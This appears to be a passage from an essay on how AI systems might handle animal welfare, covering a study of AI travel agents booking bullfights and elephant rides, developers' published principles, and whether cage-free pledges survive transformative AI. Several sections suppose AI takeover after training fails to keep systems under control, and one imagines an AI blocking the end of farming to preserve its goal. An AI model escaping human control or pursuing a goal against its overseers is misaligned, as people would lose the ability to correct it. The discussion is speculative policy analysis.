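The models may also be less steadfast than the table suggests. Human experts who reviewed 40 of the conversations gave scores 0.27 lower on average than the automatic judge, although they often disagreed with one another. A Claude model wrote the scenarios, which may have helped Claude in the first column.

People without power might have no chance to argue with the AI systems that fed them. But other AI systems could put the same pressure on those systems, for instance when a supplier offered cheaper eggs from caged hens.

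### From advice to action

A model that expresses concern for animals may not act on it. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* raises this doubt about question-and-answer tests, and Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) examined it directly in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*. They had ten models act as travel agents that could search for activities and buy tickets. Each of the 13 requests came with six to eight options, at least one of which involved something like a bullfight or an elephant ride. The customer never mentioned animal welfare, and the researchers wrote the harmful option to fit the request best.

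An agent that chose at random would have avoided harm 65% of the time, and no model did better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 64.7%, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19%. A low score doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to animals, because a model trying only to please the customer would also have picked the harmful option.

The researchers then changed the background instructions to describe a travel company that favours what is good for "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, without naming any particular activity. The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and by 48 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, while GPT-4.1 reached only 54%. Adding these few sentences changed behaviour about as much as replacing the worst model with the best. The researchers checked 3,120 transcripts and found no evidence that the models had changed their behaviour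 because they recognised a test.

Without the ethical instructions, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid activities whose cruelty had attracted more attention in the news, on Wikipedia and in web searches, with a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios. If the same held for food, an AI agent might avoid foie gras more reliably than ordinary chicken, even though chicken farming involves far more animals.

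A small elite that ruled the world would write the background instructions for its AI systems, but in an AI-run economy other AI systems would write them and might not mention animals at all.

### What developers' principles say about animals

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's document for its Claude models, called a constitution, lists the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among many things that Claude should weigh. It doesn't specify what Claude should do when that welfare conflicts with what a customer wants, such as the cheapest eggs.

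At the start of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says it wants models that meet the needs of users and developers, while it pursues its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. This statement of goals doesn't mention animals. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue. If a model trained this way worked for a meat company, the company's instructions would probably matter more than any view the model had expressed about farming.

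Neither document is final. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expects its constitution to evolve, and OpenAI says the same about the Model Spec.

Regulators have done little to fill the gap. Brazilek and colleagues write that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harm to non-human welfare as a systemic risk. But according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final version specifically identifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyber attacks and the manipulation of people.

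### Why later systems may behave differently

Lizka and West doubt that work on today's models will do much to shape the values of far more powerful ones. Developers might train those systems by methods that don't use written principles, or might remove a concern for animals that annoyed customers, for instance by making a model refuse to explain how to cook veal.

Some things do favour continuity. Companies may carry their old principles over into new training methods, and today's models produce some of the data that will train later ones. Claude, for example, already uses Anthropic's constitution to write example conversations and rank possible answers, and the company can train future versions on the results.

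The influence of the passages about animals would also depend on how people lost power. A takeover would mean that training had failed to keep the systems under control, so there would be little reason to expect those passages to have worked either. If people lost power gradually, the systems might still follow their published principles quite faithfully, and a sentence about animals could influence decisions long after people could no longer revise it.

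Competition might remove concern for animals from farming even if training had instilled it in AI managers. Lizka and West point out that farms that avoid cruelty struggle to compete today, so making farmers care more about animals would probably change little. AI managers that care about animals could face the same problem. Suppose half of all farms have such managers, and spending on better conditions slows those farms' growth from 10% to 8% a year. They would have about 29% of the market after 50 years and about 2.5% after 200 years.

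AI systems that treat animals well could lose out to competitors only if those competitors could save money by treating animals worse. A single AI system that controlled all farms could treat animals well without losing business, and so could competing systems that all had to obey the same welfare law. Concern for animals would also survive where acting on it added no cost. An AI manager that cared only slightly about animals might still choose cultivated meat if it cost the same as farmed meat.

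### Farms that outlast their customers

Rules might keep farms open whatever the AI systems valued. According to Lizka and West, the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which gives farms income even if nobody wants their meat. They worry that more laws like this, perhaps with AI systems enforcing them, could keep factory farming going after people stop eating meat.

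The effect would depend on how much the law required the government to buy. Suppose a country's farms raise 1 billion chickens a year, and demand falls by 90%. If the government buys up to 50 million unsold birds a year, farms will still raise 150 million. If the law sets no limit, they could go on raising the full billion. The US government buys only a small part of what American farms produce, and much of that food goes to schools and food banks, so the present system couldn't support the whole industry without customers.

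Human voters might eventually object to such waste, but survivors without power couldn't repeal the law. The cost might not end the law either. Buying all 79 billion chickens that farms raise for meat each year, at $4 each, would cost $316 billion, or about 0.3% of the world's present output. In an economy a hundred times larger, that would be about 0.003% of output.

Lizka and West also imagine well-meant agreements that "historical practices must be allowed to continue". People who feared losing their way of life might ask for such a guarantee while they still had some influence. Lizka and West expect many of these agreements to be short-lived but think some might last. They consider parts of US law unusually likely to survive the arrival of transformative AI. A right to continue farming would be weaker than a purchase guarantee, because it would let farms operate but give them no income.

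Lizka and West compare these laws with the contracts of dock workers, whose union negotiated payments that continued after machines took over their work. They say that most dock workers now receive money for staying at home. The comparison shows that an arrangement can outlive its original purpose, but the contracts don't require anyone to unload ships by hand. If governments paid farmers in the same way, their barns could stand empty, because farming continues without demand only when payment depends on producing animals.

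As with bans on cultivated meat, AI officials would be more likely to keep enforcing these laws if people lost power gradually than after a takeover.

### Customs that an AI might preserve

An AI might also keep farms open to leave people's way of life undisturbed. But if it only wanted people to go on enjoying roast chicken, it could serve them cultivated chicken that tasted the same, and most wouldn't notice if the barns disappeared, because few people ever see inside one. A more cautious AI might avoid changing anything it didn't fully understand, including the barns, and it might also think that replacing the meat secretly would be dishonest.

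The period an AI chose to preserve would also matter. If it preserved the way people lived in 2024, farms would kill about 88 billion land animals a year for meat. If it chose 1961, when each person ate about half as much meat, the number would be much smaller, and fewer of the animals would live on factory farms.

An AI that respected human customs might let them keep changing, as farming constantly did while people were in charge. But survivors would need a way to tell it that they no longer wanted farms.

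### Welfare rules that keep farms open

Concern for animals could prolong farming if it took the form of narrow rules. Lizka and West imagine a future in which farming would otherwise end because it had stopped being profitable. If people had given AI systems fixed beliefs about what is good or bad for farmed animals, the systems might continue farming in a form that satisfied those beliefs. A reader, Alistair Stewart, gave the example of an AI with the goal of reducing the suffering of farmed animals, which might prevent the abolition of farming because abolition would leave it with no farmed animals to help.

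Michael Dickens replied that a superintelligent AI capable of misunderstanding its goal so badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity as well. His reply is strongest for a single powerful system that pursues one goal literally, and weaker for AI officials that enforce the rules they inherited. An agency run by such officials could keep cage-free farms open for decades by inspecting and subsidizing them, without misunderstanding its goal.

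The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth says that living beings have a right not to have their genetic structure modified in ways that threaten their healthy functioning. Ben West thinks that making this rule permanent could prevent improvements, such as scientists changing farm animals so that they feel less pain.

A welfare rule could also speed up the end of farming. If a space requirement doubled the cost of eggs, a substitute that cost 50% more than eggs do now would become cheaper than eggs. A rule combined with a subsidy would be more likely to keep farms open. Partly for these reasons, Lizka and West would rather teach AI systems general values than give them specific instructions about hens.

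### Whether today's pledges would survive

Animal charities spend much of their effort persuading companies to make pledges, such as McDonald's pledge to use cage-free eggs. An estimate of how much good the charity Anima International does in Poland assumed that such pledges would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. When Lizka and West substituted a schedule that allows for AI, the median fell to 9 years. They call the schedule oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it.

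If a pledge has the same chance of becoming irrelevant every year, a median of 37 years until that happens implies a chance of about 1.9% a year, and a median of 9 years implies about 7.4%. A pledge that kept a million hens out of cages would do so for about 53 years on average at the lower rate and 13 years at the higher one, so the higher rate would reduce its value by about three quarters.

Another reader, Vasco Grilo, expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work and thought a less steep discount of 3% a year was reasonable, which is equivalent to about 33 years of full effect. A third participant thought there was a more than 50% chance that AGI would either take more than ten years to have an impact or have a less radical one.

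Lewis Bollard questioned a stronger claim, that advocates should assume a pledge will have no effect once AI has transformed the world. He set out the six outcomes for 2050 to which Dickens later gave his odds:

1. No physical people are left, because they are all uploads or something worse has happened.
2. People remain, but their food has completely changed, perhaps to cultivated meat.
3. The world changes radically. People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's, or can't afford it.
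4. The world changes radically, but McDonald's survives.
5. AGI turns out to be about as important as the internet.
6. AGI doesn't arrive.

The pledge would be irrelevant in the first three outcomes, but Bollard thought it could survive in the others. Even if McDonald's replaced all its staff with machines, he saw no clear reason for it to drop the pledge. He also didn't think the first three outcomes were obviously more likely than the last three.

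West answered that advocates shouldn't assume McDonald's promise would keep its value, though he wasn't predicting that the company would break it. Companies already feel justified in abandoning cage-free pledges when eggs become about 40% more expensive, and a complete upheaval of the world order would give them a much stronger justification. He also thought that a world able to run McDonald's without people would soon find something more profitable than keeping hens in cages. The pledge would then make no difference, even if the new method was crueler. On the last outcome, he noted that a nuclear war might prevent AGI from arriving and could also make the pledge worthless.

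Michael St Jules suggested that if McDonald's survived and people became very rich, they might hardly notice the extra cost of cage-free eggs, and farms might have given up cages without any pledge.

The exchange didn't address who would enforce the pledge. Companies keep such promises partly because campaigners can embarrass them and customers can go elsewhere. Survivors without power might be unable to do either, so the pledge would last only if the AI managers chose to honour it or a law required them to. Even then, the pledge would cover only how the hens lived, so McDonald's could keep it while buying ten times as many eggs.
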